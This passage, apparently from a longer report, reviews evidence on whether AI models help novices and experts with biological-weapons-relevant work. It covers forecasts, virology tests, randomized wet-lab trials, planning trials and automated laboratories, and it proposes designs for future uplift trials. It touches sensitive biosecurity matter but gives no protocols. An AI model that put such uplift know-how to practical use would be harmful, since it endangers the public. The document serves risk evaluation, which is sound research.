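These forecasts also concern a much smaller disaster than extinction. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before ChatGPT existed, with 169 experts and superforecasters. Both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or human extinction. To estimate how a model's knowledge affects extinction risk, an analyst would need to add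 stages to the chain for a biological agent that spreads almost everywhere, defeats every defence and leaves too few survivors to recover.

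## What laboratory experiments show

A risk model has to include an estimate of how much an AI model improves a person's chance of succeeding at each practical stage. Researchers can measure this directly by giving some people the AI model and others only the internet, having both groups attempt the work in a laboratory, and counting how many succeed. Researchers have published very few such trials, because they are slow and expensive. Most of the evidence comes from cheaper experiments in which people answer questions or write plans.

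### Written tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well test-takers can work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions, and three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the parts they took. The score is low partly because each question lists several statements and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. With four statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 16.

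In 2025 the leading model scored 43.8%, according to Chan and colleagues, and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61%.

The virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and weren't allowed to ask a colleague. In a real laboratory they could have inspected the equipment, asked for a second opinion and repeated the experiment the following week. The test therefore probably overstates a model's ability relative to a specialist's.

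A model's own score is also a poor guide to what a beginner could do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices eight sets of written questions and coding tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between AI models and the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, each working either with AI or without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

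Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, below the leading model's 43.8%, so they must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

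This is the best experimental result for the view that widely taught expertise is enough, since the novices did in hours what normally takes years of training. But it applies only to work on paper or at a computer, and only ten people did the written part. Participants also knew when they had AI, and most earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard without AI.

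### Active Site's trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether this advantage carries over to laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

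For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to learn a series of harmless procedures that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only safety training and some general advice on using AI. They were given goals without instructions and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

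The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

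On the main outcome, the AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference in growing cells was not quite statistically significant for the full groups (p = 0.059) but was significant among the regular attenders (p = 0.025).

Other measures also favoured the AI group slightly. Its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Some of these people might have finished with more time.

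### What a non-significant result can rule out

"No significant difference" can mean that AI made no difference or that the trial was too small to detect one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could change the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

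The trial rules out a very large effect. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27%, the median forecast in the survey by Parry and colleagues, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. We can be confident that the models of mid-2025 did not make a quarter of such novices competent at producing viruses within eight weeks.

The trial can't rule out that AI doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the top of the confidence interval, about 17% of the AI group would be expected to succeed, which might worry a regulator a great deal. At the bottom, AI would have made novices much less likely to succeed.

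The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The probability of at least some benefit is about 86%. This is the best available estimate, but it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had succeeded.

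The trial provides no evidence that gains multiplied from stage to stage. Three independent 1.42-fold gains would nearly triple the chance of completing the whole sequence, but the same statistical model estimates only a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the laboratory figure of 1.42 with the 4.16 from the written tasks, because the studies are so different. For example, more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, so even perfect help could not have multiplied the success rate at that task by more than 1.8.

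### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

On the execution view, the AI group failed because text can't teach practical skill. Several details of the trial fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped.

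The results for growing cells are harder to reconcile with that view. Biologists usually learn the task from a mentor, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues note that this challenges the assumption that beginners would find the task difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. So some of the practical barrier was lower than expected even without AI.

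Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, tried to find out how much this mattered by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrates on a step that required no manual skill, in which participants had to work out at a computer which of the supplied materials to combine.

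The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as passing this step because the materials they requested included the right ones. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and the later count found that only 33 chose correctly. Four of those 33 then used an unsuitable method, which left 29 people who started the lab work with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original count therefore overstated how many people failed at the lab work itself.

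Many participants failed because they had a bad plan, and a more accurate model could have given them a better one. This weakens the strongest evidence for the execution view. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

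Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a trial with newer models could find more uplift. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected much less progress. After they learned the 2025 result, their median forecast was a 7% success rate for the AI group in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They forecast this before the new analysis appeared, and they may have overcorrected for their earlier mistake. Nobody seems to have published a wet-laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so neither prediction has been tested.

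### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller trial had results more favorable to AI help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

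On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had completed it. With so few people, these results are close to meaningless as a measurement. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable to AI about one time in four. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably reduced the gap between the groups.

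The organisers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The volunteers found the video and audio distracting and mostly relied on the text. The final version of the study used o1, which seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

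Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials like theirs should aim for detailed observation rather than statistical significance, because people differ too much and samples will always be small. The analysis of Active Site's notebooks shows how much such observation can add. But a regulator deciding whether a model doubles a novice's chances needs a reliable estimate of the effect, and ten people are too few to provide one.

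### Planning trials with students and experts

Planning trials fall between a written test and laboratory work. Participants write a plan for an attack or a protocol for a difficult procedure, and specialists grade it without anyone carrying it out.

The first of these trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are more than three years old, though people still sometimes cite them as evidence that chatbots add nothing to a search engine. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without AI models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the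 experts gained 0.88 points from the model and the students 0.25, but neither gain was significant.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that novices in its trials did somewhat better with a model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail. A few months later, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to turn on its ASL-3 protections. These trials had only about eight to ten participants, so the ratio is very uncertain.

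Anthropic has also tested specialists. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that people with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In 2026, Anthropic reported trials for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, who averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

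The Mythos result is important because specialists supposedly already have graduate-level knowledge in their own fields, so a model that raises their scores this much must be providing something else, such as knowledge from neighbouring fields, error checking or speed. This fits Moulange's argument that people in the middle of the skill range have the most to gain. It is weaker support for the view that only scarce expertise should count, because better plans for a known kind of work don't show that a model can replace a leading specialist on something new.

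In a small 2025 trial, Esvelt asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, a new subject that they hadn't studied. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, partly because the models' false statements misled them. The difference was not statistically significant and the models are now old, but the result suggests that AI help can be least reliable where few people know enough to correct it.

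In the most elaborate planning trial, from Amazon, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had typically taken at least one relevant university course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with a model from the start, some planned without one, and some planned without one and then used the model to revise their plans the next day. Specialists graded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans without knowing which group had written them.

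By one measure, the model sometimes gave instructions in all four fields that were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. But the researchers could confirm a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological field. A threshold based on the quality of a model's explanations would therefore have applied to all four kinds of weapon, while one based on measured uplift would have applied only to radiological weapons. The two thresholds would have differed even though the participants did only desk work.

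Nobody has measured how much AI helps trained people with laboratory work. A mid-2026 literature review identified 11 relevant uplift trials, but none was conducted in a wet laboratory with experts, or even with people who had some experience. This gap matters because AI may help these people most.

### Laboratories run by machines

A model connected to laboratory machines might not need a person to do any of the physical work. Three recent benchmarks test whether it would still need a person's judgement.

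*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received the information that the scientists had at the time and were asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34 to 48%), and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33 to 49%). The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

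That is unusually direct evidence that a model can fail to use knowledge it has. However, the grading assumes that the laboratory made the right decision, and an agent might have proposed a good idea that the scientists didn't think of. The benchmark also comes from a company that hopes to sell its services, and each agent attempted each task only once.

*TwinLab-Bench* (November 2026) has agents design experiments in simulations built mostly from real laboratory data. The best model averaged below 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same month, introduced 100 tasks in interpreting raw results. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tasks than its predecessor but still had weaknesses.

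Operating the equipment is another difficulty. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which AI agents ran a powerful microscope. A model's performance on questions about the subject did not reliably predict how well it did the work. The review also mentions A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new materials, as a warning about early claims. In January 2026 its developers corrected their claims about how many of the materials were new and how well the syntheses had worked.

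Some demonstrations have withstood scrutiny better. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. A two-armed robot called BioMARS, directed by several AI models, grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Scholars of tacit knowledge consider growing cells hard to automate, so BioMARS is limited evidence against their view.

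The largest demonstration connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the aim was to make a standard test protein more cheaply. The model designed a batch of experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the protein cost $422 per gram, down from the previous record of $698.

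People still did a good deal of the work:

| Work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and setting the limits | People |
| Designing the mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Checking that the robots could run each design | Ordinary software |
| Running the experiments | Robots |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | People |

The model also wasn't the only cause of the result. Buntz (2026) notes in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, and the paper describing the record to beat. But the scientists also improved two of the biological ingredients in that round, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model.

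The project also avoided one of the hardest parts of biology, keeping cells alive, by making protein in a mixture of cell parts. The problem was ideal for a machine because each experiment was small and had a single number to improve.

People who think agency and physical means make the difference can cite this result, since GPT-5 chose thousands of experiments by itself and machines carried them out. But GPT-5 did not initiate the project, get the materials or repair the robots. The cycle of choosing and running experiments worked only inside a building that people had designed for it and kept supplied.

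Remote laboratories could let people without bench skills pay to have robots run their experiments. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened its automated laboratory to outside customers, who can describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for it, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. This weakens the barrier of practical skill, but the work then passes through a company that knows what it is being asked to do. Customers would need the company's permission, a restriction similar to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI systems in general.

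General-purpose robots are much further from replacing people. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a robot-control model for laboratory work and defines four levels of competence, from apprentice to scientist. An apprentice can do single actions such as picking up a container or opening a door. Beyond such actions, the model can complete several fixed procedures, but only in simulation. Its developers call the gap between their results and a system that could be trusted with a real experiment "substantial", because real laboratories have contamination, variable ingredients and unexpected faults.

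Scientists have so far seen little change in their laboratory work from AI. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders reported by R&D World, 54% said AI was delivering value in regulatory paperwork, and 1% said the same of the wet laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar finding from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in September. Legitimate scientists have money, training and good reason to use a tool that works, so their experience is some evidence that AI doesn't yet transform practical work. But beginners have different needs, and a tool that adds little for a professional might still help them.

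### A decisive trial

A larger version of Active Site's trial, with current models, would settle most of the dispute about novices. How much larger it must be depends on how big an improvement would matter. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in 2025, a one-sided test like Active Site's would need roughly the following numbers of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement.

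| Success rate with AI | Multiple | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5 | 25 |
| 22% | 3.3 | 65 |
| 13% | 2 | 250 |
| 9.4% | 1.42 | 1,200 |

A repeat of the trial at its original size could therefore detect a gain of 15 percentage points, the example Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives in a post for METR (2026). It would probably miss a doubling of the success rate. One remedy, which Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, is to let everyone attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. If half of the control group completes a stage, about 65 people in each group would be enough to detect a 1.42-fold gain at that stage. Results for each stage would also show where people fail, which can't be learned from the final success rate.

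A third group, with a human expert available by video, would help show whether beginners fail because of bad advice or a lack of manual skill. If beginners with the human expert did much better than those with AI, the model's advice would be the problem, and better models could fix it. If neither kind of adviser helped, the execution view would be much better supported. Active Site's participants also had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. A trial meant to estimate the danger from a determined attacker should give people longer to learn.

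Even then, the result would apply only to novices who have a laboratory and all the materials. Active Site supplied both, and its participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. A trial with trained biologists would be more informative about attackers like Ivins or Endo, and its organisers could use equally harmless procedures. METR expects trials with experts to be harder to run. To test the agency view, a trial would need a group in which people carry out the model's instructions and make no decisions themselves.

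Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written test of biology research skills. But the trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while participants were still working in the lab. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any particular model, and using them to check what results on the quicker written tests mean. That works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

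Developers would also have to decide beforehand which result would make them act. The forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded in a future trial and at 1.3% if half did. METR argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them.
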